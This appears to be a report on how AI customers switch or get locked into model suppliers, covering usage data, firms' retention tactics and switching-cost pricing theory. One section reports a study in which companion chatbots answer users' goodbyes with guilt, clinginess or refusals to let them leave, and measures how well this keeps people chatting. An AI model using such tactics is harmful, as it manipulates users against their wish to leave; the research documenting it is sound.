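Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter's users by the month in which they first used a model, then counted how many were still using it in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. About 40% of the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, as were about 40% of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. People who started later left faster. Even keeping 40% after five months is equivalent to losing about 17% of the remaining users every month.

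GPT-4o mini had a similar group of loyal early users, who started in July 2024. With Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, every group of users left quickly.

The researchers call this the "glass slipper" effect, after Cinderella. They suggest that customers with a task too difficult for any existing model try each new one until one does it well. These customers then build their software around that model and have little reason to look further. Customers whose tasks several models can do keep switching models.

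This explanation combines satisfaction with lock-in, and retention figures can't separate the two.

Timing could also explain why early users stayed longer. Someone who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May could use it for about four months before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, while someone who started in August had a newer version to try within weeks. The study counts people who upgraded as having left the old model, even though they remained Anthropic customers.

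Some of DeepSeek's users stopped using its models and later came back. Among people who started using R1 in April 2025, the share who were active rose again around the third month. The same happened around the second month for people who started using a version of V3 in July. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users had tried other models and found that DeepSeek suited their work better. If so, they found switching easy enough to do twice, and their return is good evidence that they were satisfied with DeepSeek. But some may have had no work for a model during the gap.

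### The shift to open models in 2026

Between January and July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) lost most of their share of OpenRouter's tokens. The table shows Taboga's estimates, in trillions of tokens a week.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from the four developers | Everything else | The four developers' share |
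|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The four developers' closed models handled nearly three times as many tokens on OpenRouter in July as in January. Their share fell because use of all other models grew almost sixteenfold. OpenRouter's weekly total rose by 50.5 trillion tokens, and these closed models accounted for only 17% of the increase.

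"Everything else" includes closed models from other companies, so open models' share was less than the remaining 77%. Tunguz puts it at 69.1% in a more recent snapshot.

American companies took part in this shift. Chinese models handled 4.5% of their tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025 and 46% in the highest week by mid-2026, according to a CNBC investigation cited in Park's *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46% of US enterprise token*. The share had been at least 30% every week since early February, which is too long to be explained by brief curiosity about one new model.

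These totals could have come about in very different ways. Every company that used Claude in January may still have been using it for the same work in July, while companies gave large new jobs to DeepSeek because it was cheap. Or many companies may have replaced Claude with DeepSeek, and new customers took their place at Anthropic. Taboga takes the shift as a sign that customers are not permanently attached to closed models. That is probably right for new work, but only records of individual customers would show whether existing work moved too.

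Two other platforms recorded a similar rise. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to many models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open models' share of tokens on the gateway rose from 11% in April to 29% in June. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the share reached 56% in August.

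Databricks, which sells data and AI services to businesses, publishes an index based on its own gateway. Open models' share there rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). The index covers more than 10,000 organisations, so its customers may be more typical of established businesses than OpenRouter's app developers are. But the open-model share counts only models that Databricks hosts. If a company stopped using Claude through Databricks and bought it directly from Anthropic, the share would rise even though the company hadn't changed models.

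### Tokens, spending and customers

Open models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens in June but accounted for less than 4% of its customers' spending, so on average their tokens cost at most about a tenth as much as those of closed models. Only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers regularly used an open model that month, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

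An example shows how all three figures can be true at once. Suppose seven of a gateway's eight customers each send 10 billion tokens a month to a closed model at $2 per million, and the eighth sends 30 billion a month to an open model at 20 cents per million.

| | Closed | Open | Open models' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 7 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Tokens | 70 billion | 30 billion | 30% |
| Spending | $140,000 | $6,000 | 4% |

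If the eighth customer doubled its use, open models' share of tokens would rise to 46% without anybody changing models. A few heavy users can have this much influence in practice. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that a business user at the 99th percentile spends 281 times as much as the median user.

Token shares show which models are used most and help to predict demand for chips. Spending shows which developers can pay for their next model. The share of customers using each model is the closest of the three to a measure of switching, but it counts a company that adds an open model for one small job the same as a company that moves all its work to one.

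A change in the mix of models can also look like a price cut. Vercel's average price per token fell by 23.2% in August. If closed tokens cost ten times as much as open ones, the shift from June's mix of models to August's would lower the average by a third, even if no seller changed its prices.

Shares of tokens and spending also differ among closed models. Blake reports that in early November, Anthropic received 70.1% of Databricks customers' spending on closed models and handled 61.5% of the tokens. Its tokens therefore cost nearly 50% more on average than other closed developers' tokens. Databricks calculates spending from list prices, so the figures exclude any discounts large customers negotiated.

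Payment records suggest a smaller shift to open models than token counts do. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, said in August that business spending on open models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate. Kharazian told Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, that adoption tends to spike when a new Chinese model attracts attention. This is consistent with the gateways' figures, because a company can move a lot of work to an open model and pay very little for it. Some of the spending may also be hard to identify, because a company that uses an open model through Amazon pays Amazon, and the payment may not show which model it used.

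### Trying a second provider and moving to one

In July 2026, 64% of the companies using Databricks' gateway had used only one provider. By 2 November, the figure had fallen to 28%, according to Le Monde Informatique. Databricks counts GPT and OpenAI's open models as one provider, and does the same for Google's models, so a company using several models from one supplier still counts as using one provider.

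However, each company's count is cumulative, so it can only go up. It includes every provider the company has used since 20 July, even if the company sent it only one request. The July figure covers less than two weeks, so some companies that regularly used two providers may not have needed the second one yet.

The share of companies using a single provider fell from 64% to 28% in about 15 weeks. It would have fallen by the same amount if 5% to 6% of the remaining single-provider companies had tried a second provider each week, even if they had all gone straight back to the first. Databricks' figures show that most companies have access to a second provider and have tried one. To show that companies divide their work between providers, Databricks would have to report how many used at least two in the same week and how much work each provider got.

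Interviews from that summer suggest that many companies were still testing. SmartBear, a software company, was working out whether open models could handle some of its requests more cheaply. Its vice-president for AI, Fitz Nowlan, told Kulp that the company had spent a year and a half finding valuable uses for AI without worrying much about cost. Smartsheet, which makes work-management software, mostly used Anthropic's and Amazon's models and was exploring open ones. Scott Likens, an AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, said clients often asked about open models, but "I don't see it at scale at this point".

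Nowlan's account suggests another reason companies might stay with an expensive model for a while and then leave. A company that doesn't yet know what AI is good for gains little from cutting the bill. Once it has a working product and many users, even a small saving on each request is worth having. Iz Beltagy of the research institute AI2 told Kulp that companies at this stage are among the most interested in open models, along with banks and healthcare companies that want to keep data on their own machines. Many companies could therefore review, at about the same time, the contracts and habits they formed while experimenting.

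A few companies have changed both model and developer. Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku with Alibaba's Qwen for most of its chat service. A company with a lot of traffic and good engineers can therefore switch, but these examples don't show how common switching is, because a company that saves millions of dollars is more likely to talk about its move than one that tests a cheaper model and gives up.

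Gateways don't record people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the developers' own apps, and subscription counts can give a misleading picture of how often these people switch. Someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription may keep using the free version, so a fall in subscribers would exaggerate the loss of users. Someone who starts paying for Claude may still use ChatGPT every day, so a rise in Claude's subscribers wouldn't show how many users ChatGPT had lost. Researchers could distinguish these cases by following the same people across several assistants and recording both payments and use.

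### What sudden changes reveal

A launch or price cut can serve as a natural experiment because it changes what one provider offers on a known date. After Google launched Gemini 4 Neon in late 2026, its share of OpenRouter customers' combined spending on Google and Anthropic models rose by more than ten percentage points in a week to 51.5%, its first lead over Anthropic that year, according to Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026).

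Customers responded quickly, but they didn't necessarily leave Anthropic. If spending on Claude had stayed the same, a 50% rise in spending on Gemini would have produced a ten-point change. Some of that increase could have come from existing Gemini users upgrading to a more expensive model, or from people testing it. The share of spending a few months after the launch would be better evidence of a lasting move.

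Open models' share on Databricks reached about 33% in September and then settled at around 31% while OpenAI was cutting its prices sharply. Customers who had been about to move to an open model may have chosen a cheaper closed one instead. If so, many of them cared more about price than about whether the weights were open. Le Monde Informatique warns that the timing alone doesn't prove this, and open models may have already taken most of the work that was easy to move.

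### Which patterns would show lock-in

Comparing a company's new projects with its existing ones can help detect lock-in, because new projects have no old prompts or tests to replace. Suppose a company keeps 90% of its existing projects on Claude but chooses Claude for only 30% of similar new ones. It would probably move some of the old projects if switching took no time or money. If it also chose Claude for 90% of the new projects, it would be a satisfied customer. The projects must be similar because a company might sensibly use Claude for programming and DeepSeek for a new translation service.

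The pattern in OpenRouter's 2026 figures is a little like the first company's. The four developers' closed models accounted for 62% of tokens in January but only 17% of the growth in tokens over the next six months. However, the figures combine many customers and every kind of work, so the new work may simply have been easier or more sensitive to price.

Databricks' data contain another possible sign of lock-in. The company tested models on coding tasks from its own engineers, and GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 both succeeded 89.1% of the time. The average task cost 5 cents with Luna and $1.62 with Opus, yet Anthropic still received most of the money that customers spent on closed models. Lock-in could explain this, but customers may also have had harder work than Databricks' engineers, or not yet had time to test Luna.

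Model retirements are more revealing, because customers then have to test a replacement whether they stay or leave. If 2% of customers leave in a normal month and 10% leave when the provider retires their model, the work of testing was probably holding many of them back. If the rate stays at 2%, customers either prefer their provider or are held back by something else, such as contracts or stored data. The comparison works best when the provider's replacement is at least as good as the old model and has the same price, since otherwise customers may leave because the offer got worse.

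Most developers in Kim's study of retired models stayed with the same provider. That suggests they were satisfied, or at least that testing wasn't the main reason they stayed. But few of their updates mentioned tests, so many may have accepted the provider's suggested replacement without comparing it with alternatives.

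## What firms do to keep their users

A supplier can keep customers by giving them a better product or by making it harder to leave, and many of its methods do both. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether customers would still get the benefit if leaving were easy. An assistant that remembers its user is just as helpful if the user can copy those memories to a rival, so blocking the copying helps the supplier only by making it harder to leave.

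A firm's intentions are harder to show because few companies write down that they want to trap customers. Most of the evidence comes from their conduct, and some consists of accusations that no court has tested.

### Memory and import tools

In late 2024 OpenAI wrote a strategy document for ChatGPT that later became public in the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. Futurism quotes the document's plan for a "super-assistant" that "knows you, understands what you care about" and helps with a wide range of tasks. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT future just revealed*, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to become each user's "interface to the internet". The Decoder reports that OpenAI also saw human interaction as a competitor.

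The quoted passages are OpenAI's own words, so there is little doubt that it wanted ChatGPT to know its users well and take up a large part of their lives online. But they describe a more useful product, not a plan to make leaving harder. Much of the document is also blacked out.

Suppose an assistant's memory saves someone ten minutes a week, and a new assistant would take eight weeks to learn as much. If the new one learned at a steady pace, the user would spend about 40 minutes repeating explanations after switching. An import tool could cut that to a few minutes. Anthropic's tool gives people a prompt to paste into their old assistant, which then lists what it has stored about them. They paste that list into Claude. The new supplier has a strong incentive to offer such a tool, but how well it works depends on how complete the old assistant's list is.

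Developers also want to keep users for the data they produce. Taboga notes that conversations, corrections and signs of satisfaction are a by-product of serving people, and that rivals can't easily buy or reproduce them. OpenAI, for example, uses data on the preferences of its many consumer subscribers to train its models to give better answers. Training on this data improves the product for everyone who stays, but doesn't make it harder for any one of them to leave.

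### Bundles and defaults

A supplier can sell a range of models so that customers who want something cheaper or faster don't have to look elsewhere. Anthropic's range runs from Fable through Opus and Sonnet down to Haiku, and OpenAI's includes Sol, Terra and Luna. Taboga notes that a rival who matches one model doesn't automatically win the customers who use the others. A wider range is a better product, but a company that uses three Claude models has to replace all three if it leaves.

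Bundling an assistant with another product affects rivals more directly. In January 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to its consumer Microsoft 365 plans, which include Word and Excel, and raised the US price by $3 a month. It said the increase reflected features it had added over twelve years. Someone who already has Copilot will pay $20 a month for a rival only if it is worth $20 a month more to them than Copilot.

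An assistant inside Word is convenient, but customers would have the same convenience if it were an optional extra. Microsoft bundled Copilot and raised the price, while keeping a cheaper plan without it. In October 2025 Australia's competition regulator sued the company, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million customers by hiding the cheaper plan to keep them on the more expensive one. Microsoft apologised the following month for not being clearer.

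Phone makers can give an assistant an advantage by preinstalling it. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that Google was paying Samsung to install Gemini on its phones. That September, the judge in the US search case barred Google from making exclusive deals for Gemini but let it keep paying for placement. OpenAI wants a place on phones too, and 9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone* interprets the company's strategy document as a challenge to Apple's assistant, Siri.

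A default saves people the trouble of setting up an assistant. It may not make leaving any harder, because it works mainly on people who never consider the alternatives. In the search-engine experiment by Allcott and colleagues, about a third of users didn't think about the choice, even though switching took almost no effort.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta installed its own assistant in WhatsApp and then shut out competing assistants. Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. Online travel agents use it to talk to customers, and AI companies used it to offer ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia inside the app, according to *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026). Teresa Ribera is in charge of competition policy at the European Commission,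 the EU's executive.

Meta pre-installed Meta AI in WhatsApp in March 2025. Italy's competition authority opened an investigation that July because Meta might be "imposing" the assistant on its users, according to the authority's announcement, *A576*.

On 15 October, Meta introduced terms banning companies from the WhatsApp API if AI was the main thing they offered. The Italian Competition Authority quotes a clause that let Meta decide "in its sole discretion" which companies this covered. A travel agent could keep a chatbot that helped with bookings, but ChatGPT was banned. The ban applied immediately to new companies and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp.

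On 24 December, Italy ordered Meta to suspend WhatsApp terms that barred rival AI chatbots. The Italian Competition Authority's press release, *A576* (2025), warned of "serious and irreparable harm to competition" while the investigation continued. Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed" and said that AI chatbots strained systems not designed for them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025).

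The European Commission opened its own investigation that month. In March 2026 Meta let rival assistants return for a fee, but the Commission provisionally found that the fee had the same effect as the ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before October (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Ribera said the Commission had last used this power in 2019.

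In *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, Chan (2026) reports that Meta replied that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would now get for free a product that many European businesses pay for. Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta, says Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August.

The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, it rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored real access. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* reported that Italy had closed its case in June because the Commission had extended its investigation to cover Italy.

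Ribera said that Meta seemed to expect to use WhatsApp's reach to benefit its own assistant and shut out rivals. That is an inference from Meta's conduct, and the Commission has so far found only that Meta appears "at first sight" to have broken the law. But the inference is reasonable, because if chatbots were overloading the system, Meta could have limited the number of messages or charged enough to cover the extra cost for every kind of business. Ribera called the fee too high for competitors to sustain but gave no details. Comparing the fee with Meta's costs would be the best way to test Meta's explanation.

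Removing ChatGPT from WhatsApp did not improve Meta AI, though having Meta AI there may be useful. People could still use ChatGPT in its own app, which gives some support to Meta's claim that rivals don't need WhatsApp. A little-known start-up loses more from being shut out of WhatsApp, because it has to persuade each user to download another app.

### Subscriptions that work only in the seller's tools

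Taboga notes that developers sell coding agents mainly through subscriptions rather than by the token. For a heavy user, a subscription can be much cheaper than buying the same tokens through the API, but the discount may apply only in the seller's own software.

In January 2026, Anthropic began blocking people from using Claude subscriptions in other companies' coding tools, such as OpenCode. Some of these tools had been identifying themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. Anthropic said the tools produced unusual traffic and made problems hard to diagnose. Subscribers could still use Claude in these tools by paying API prices.

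Suppose a programmer pays $100 a month for a Claude subscription and uses tokens that would cost $400 through the API. Using the same model in OpenCode, at the API price, would cost $300 more a month. This gives the programmer a reason to stay in Claude Code, which also makes it harder to leave Claude. OpenCode works with models from many developers, so its users can try a rival by changing a setting, whereas Claude Code users would also have to learn a new tool.

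Anthropic had a plausible reason to care which tool people used. Liu and Han found that the choice of harness could change the cost of a task three- or fourfold for some models, and a seller that charges a flat fee has to bear that cost. But token limits would control the expense in any tool, and Anthropic already had them. The restriction probably helps Anthropic run its service efficiently and keeps subscribers away from software that makes switching easy, though Anthropic's public explanation covers only efficiency.

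### Limits on what other companies can build

A developer can also offer a new model in its own products before selling it to others. OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, in its coding tools on 15 September 2025 and in the API eight days later. That delay is too short to push many customers into OpenAI's tools, and a staged launch also gives a company time to find faults.

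Lambert predicts in Interconnects that developers will hold back their best models for longer. A delay of several months would put pressure on companies that build coding tools on other developers' models, because their customers would have to choose between the tool they liked and the newest model. Holding back a model can save scarce computing power and make distillation harder, but it doesn't improve the model.

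Firms can restrict customers more openly through their terms of service. OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products or train competing models. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's API for breaking its terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was normal in the industry.

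The terms are clearly meant, from their wording, to restrict competitors. The justification is that a rival could otherwise copy an expensive model by collecting its answers, as Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing. Most customers aren't building a rival to Claude, so the terms don't affect their daily work.

Terms that bar customers from using a model's outputs to build competing products could make it harder for a company to leave its supplier. Suppose a company has a million answers that Claude wrote for its customers and its staff corrected. These would be ideal for training a small open-weight model to take over the work. If the supplier regards that model as a competing product, the company has to write new examples or risk a dispute.

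### Discounts and acquisitions

Discounts for committed spending, such as those in Anthropic's multi-year contracts, can reflect real savings for the supplier. Predictable income lets it order computing capacity years ahead instead of renting it at short notice.

The commitment discourages a customer from using a second supplier as well as from leaving. Suppose a company has promised to spend $100,000 a month and uses exactly that much. A rival offers to do a fifth of the work for $5,000 instead of $20,000. If the company accepts, it still owes the first supplier $100,000, so its total bill rises to $105,000. It benefits from the rival's 75% lower price only if it has other work to fill the gap. The customer accepts this higher cost of leaving in return for a discount, and both sides agree to the exchange openly in a written contract.

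AI developers have also bought companies whose tools programmers already use. In December 2025 Anthropic bought Bun, free software that runs JavaScript programs and that Claude Code relies on. Anthropic said it would keep Bun open source. If it does, rivals can keep using Bun or make their own version, so the purchase can make Claude Code faster and more reliable without making it much harder for users to leave.

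xAI's purchases may have given it a stronger hold on users. Taboga lists data on how developers use Cursor, a popular coding tool, among the assets xAI has gained through recent acquisitions. Such data can show which suggestions programmers accept and which they rewrite, and xAI can use it to improve its models. A developer that controls a coding tool can also make its own model the default or remove a rival's. Those possibilities don't show what xAI intended, and better training data would benefit users even if the tool continued to offer every rival's model on equal terms.

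### Chatbots that ask users to stay

Companion apps offer an AI character as a friend, partner or source of emotional support. When a user says goodbye, some of these characters try to keep the user talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how often this happens and whether it works.

Some users say goodbye to chatbots, which signals to the app that they are about to leave. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

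The researchers then had GPT-4o play the part of a user in six companion apps. It held 200 conversations in each app, exchanging four pairs of messages with a character before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative, for instance by ignoring it or making the user feel guilty. They counted 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average for these five was 37.4%. The sixth app, the wellness-focused Flourish, produced none.

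These figures don't show that the companies designed the replies. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, and a model trained on fiction may write a clingy character without anyone at the company asking for one. De Freitas and colleagues infer a motive from the apps' business models, since advertising, subscriptions and purchases all bring in more money when people stay longer. Flourish's result suggests that a company can prevent such replies.

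To measure the effect, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a character called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie replied at random with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from real apps. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines both sets of results.

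| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Extra time in chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
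| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative messages kept people longer than the ordinary farewell. Hinting at something more to say worked best, with about six times as much extra time and nearly 16 times as many messages as the ordinary farewell. It added 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation. Part of that gain is almost automatic, because the obvious response to "I want to say one more thing" is to ask what it is.

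Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint, while anger led people to send short replies to the more aggressive messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative message. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and about 43% of people replied politely.

Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared chats of five and fifteen minutes. The hint worked equally well after both, so its effect didn't depend on a long relationship with the character. It raised people's curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but left their enjoyment at about 57.

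The most effective message, the hint, didn't make people significantly more likely to say they would quit, whereas refusing to let the user go and claiming to need the user both did. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas said that companies using some of the tactics could lose users, reputation or money in court. A company worried about these losses could switch to the hint and keep most of the benefit.

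The experiments show that a chatbot can prolong a conversation, but none measured whether people came back the next day or cancelled a subscription, so they don't show that it can keep a customer. The tactics also don't make it harder to switch to another app, and a longer conversation doesn't improve the product if the user didn't want or enjoy the extra time.

### Would the same tactics work in ChatGPT or Claude?

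De Freitas and colleagues chose to study companion apps rather than general assistants, and they didn't find that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini use these tactics. But Jessie ran on a general-purpose model, so such models can produce them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that people also turn to ChatGPT and Claude for therapy and social support, and the results are most likely to apply to these users. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula has less reason to say goodbye or worry about hurting the assistant's feelings.

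The supplier's incentives differ too. On a flat subscription, every extra message costs the seller money, so a developer gains when users renew each month but not when they have longer conversations. A developer that sells advertising does gain from longer conversations, because they leave room for more advertisements. The findings are therefore more relevant to an assistant that carries advertising, as ChatGPT began to do in tests in 2026, than to one that earns nearly all its money from businesses.

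A general assistant could use a milder tactic, such as ending each answer with an offer to do something more, which is often helpful. A supplier could test whether its offers help by leaving them out for a random group of users. If those users got as much done in fewer messages and came back just as often, the offers were mostly wasting people's time.

### What open-weight developers do

Developers of open models can't stop a customer from taking the weights to another host, so they try to make their own service the easiest place to run those models. Alibaba, for example, rents out machines to run its Qwen models.

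A company that runs Qwen on Alibaba's cloud may also keep its databases and access controls there. It can download the model in an afternoon, but moving everything connected to it takes much longer. The cloud therefore makes the model more useful but also makes leaving harder, even though the company could run the model elsewhere. Alibaba has a clear commercial interest in keeping these customers, but its business model alone doesn't show that it tries to make leaving difficult.

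Moonshot began selling Kimi K3 before publishing the weights, so early customers had to buy it from Moonshot, and some may have stayed once their software was working. Its licence also openly restricts large hosting companies, which may help Moonshot pay for its next model but can leave customers with fewer or more expensive alternatives.

Developers of closed models also use open ones to keep customers. Google offers the Gemma family for devices from phones to servers, built with the same research as its main closed models. Taboga compares such releases to the way software companies came to embrace Linux. A company that wants a small model on its own machines can choose Gemma over Qwen and keep working with Google. It can also run Gemma without paying Google, so Google keeps that customer only if its paid services are worth buying.

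## Whether prices rise and access narrows once customers depend on a supplier

A supplier can exploit customers who depend on it by raising prices or reducing access, but a price rise alone doesn't prove exploitation. DeepSeek more than doubled the price of V4 Pro in August 2026, even though anyone could buy the same model elsewhere.

### Cheap at first, expensive later

In the 1980s, the economist Paul Klemperer worked out how companies set prices when customers find it costly to leave. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) begins with the simplest case, in which two identical sellers compete for one customer over two periods and neither can commit in the first period to its second-period price.

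Suppose serving a customer costs a supplier 10 per period, and switching suppliers costs the customer 4. In the second period, a rival can't charge less than 10 without losing money, so switching would cost the customer at least 14. The current supplier can therefore charge just under 14 and make a profit of almost 4. Both suppliers know this from the start, so each will accept a loss of up to 4 in the first period to win the customer.

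first price = cost − switching cost = 10 − 4 = 6

later price = cost + switching cost = 10 + 4 = 14

The customer pays 20 over the two periods, the same as if switching were free, because the early discount offsets the higher price the supplier charges once the customer is locked in. The price swing can still do harm, because customers who can vary how much they buy will buy too much at 6 and too little at 14. For example, a company might build many AI agents while tokens are cheap and later have to shut some down.

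### When the early discount is too small

The customer gets the full discount only if sellers compete away all of their later profit. Suppose one seller is well funded, but its only rival can't afford to lose more than 1 on a new customer. The rival's lowest price is 9, so the richer seller can win the customer at just under 9 and charge 14 later. A second well-funded seller would restore the full discount. OpenAI can raise billions from investors and Google has its advertising profits, so unequal funding is probably a bigger problem for small developers' customers than for people choosing between ChatGPT and Gemini.

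Customers who don't look ahead lose nothing by it when the sellers are identical, because both will charge 14 later, but they can lose when the sellers differ. Suppose switching costs 4, and seller A's cost will fall to 6 in the second period while seller B's stays at 10. A customer who chose A will then pay 14, because B can't charge less than 10, while a customer who chose B will pay only 10, because A could charge as little as 6.

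A customer who looks ahead will therefore choose A only if its first price is at least 4 lower than B's. One who looks only at the first price will accept A at just under 10, because B can't afford to charge less than 10.

| | First price | Later price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical sellers | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Rival can lose only 1 per customer | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| A becomes cheaper, customer looks ahead | 6 | 14 | 20 |
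| A becomes cheaper, customer doesn't look ahead | 10 | 14 | 24 |

Sellers may also spend their expected profit on marketing instead of discounts, or they may avoid very low introductory prices because these attract people who will never pay the full price.

New buyers also change the result. Suppose new suppliers can enter freely and each customer has a 75% chance of still needing the service in the next period. In Farrell and Klemperer's version of this market, ignoring interest, newcomers pay 7 and existing customers pay 11. If a supplier charged existing customers more than 11, they would leave, because they could pay 4 to switch and then buy at 7. The supplier loses 3 on each newcomer at first, then earns 1 a period for an average of three more periods.

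Many sellers charge old and new customers the same price, either by choice or because they can't tell them apart. That price is a compromise between a high one for customers who find it hard to leave and a low one that attracts newcomers. In one economic model, this price is lower when the market grows faster. This matters for AI because OpenRouter's traffic grew fourteenfold in a year. Prices could stay low while new customers arrive quickly and rise once growth slows, so today's price cuts are weak evidence that lock-in is harmless.

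Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs usually raise both prices and profits.

### Why some economists expect lower prices

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006) challenged that conclusion in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* In their economic model, products differ and a good enough offer can still win a rival's customers. They fitted the model to data on orange juice and margarine and found that adding switching costs could lower prices. A later version of the paper treats people's habit of buying the same brand as a psychological switching cost.

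A switching cost gives a seller a reason to charge existing customers more, but it also makes each new customer more valuable, which is a reason to cut prices. When the switching cost is small, a seller can't raise prices much before customers leave, so the incentive to cut prices can be stronger. Cabral (2008), in *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices*, argues that low switching costs reduce prices fairly generally.

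*Re-examining the effects of switching costs* finds that switching costs lower prices in the long run unless customers are much more patient than sellers. Fabra and Garcia, in *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, also expect lower prices in the long run, but find that a dominant company can keep prices high for a while. They conclude that switching costs are a worry only in concentrated markets. The market for the best closed AI models may be one of these, since a few companies sell them.

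Toll-free phone numbers are a closer comparison to business software than orange juice is. An American business that changed phone companies used to lose its 800 number, which it might have printed on all its advertisements. Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, studied what happened once businesses could keep their numbers when they switched. AT&T and MCI cut their prices, most of all on large contracts, where customers had probably been more locked in.

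This happened in a fast-growing market where old and new customers paid the same prices. The phone companies evidently gained more from charging locked-in customers extra than they would have from competing harder for new ones. Rapid growth may therefore not protect AI customers from higher prices, at least where switching is hard. Moving a chatbot with a six-line prompt to another supplier may be more like changing orange juice brands, while moving a large coding agent may be more like giving up an 800 number.

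### What has happened to AI prices

The price of a given level of ability has fallen fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found a thirteenfold fall each year since 2023 across five tests of mathematics, science and games. According to CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a task requiring a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as it had a year earlier.

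Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. But that price may come from a different supplier, and a locked-in customer would have to switch to get it. Tracking the price of a model that customers already use is a better way to look for capture.

Closed models mostly keep their launch price while they are on sale. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by usage, closed models' prices changed in only 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open models. A new closed model also tends to cost about as much as the one it replaces. This is very different from starting with a low price and more than doubling it once customers depend on the supplier. However, a supplier can still take advantage of that dependence at a flat price if the model becomes much cheaper to run and the supplier keeps the saving.

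The best models have become cheaper too, though much more slowly. In March 2023 GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40 and can do far more. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier, which are declines of about 47% and 36% a year.

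Prices fell further in 2026. *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (CodeReport Global, 2026) lists a 20% cut to OpenAI's mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra in July, and the larger cut to Luna. It also lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens, down from $25 for Opus 4.8. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that public indexes of token prices had fallen sharply by October.

### Higher bills at lower prices

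A customer's bill can rise while prices fall:

bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

If the price per token halves, each task uses three times as many tokens and the company runs four times as many tasks, the bill goes up sixfold. Most of that increase comes from running more tasks, but each task also costs 50% more. Whether the customer is worse off depends on how much better the results are.

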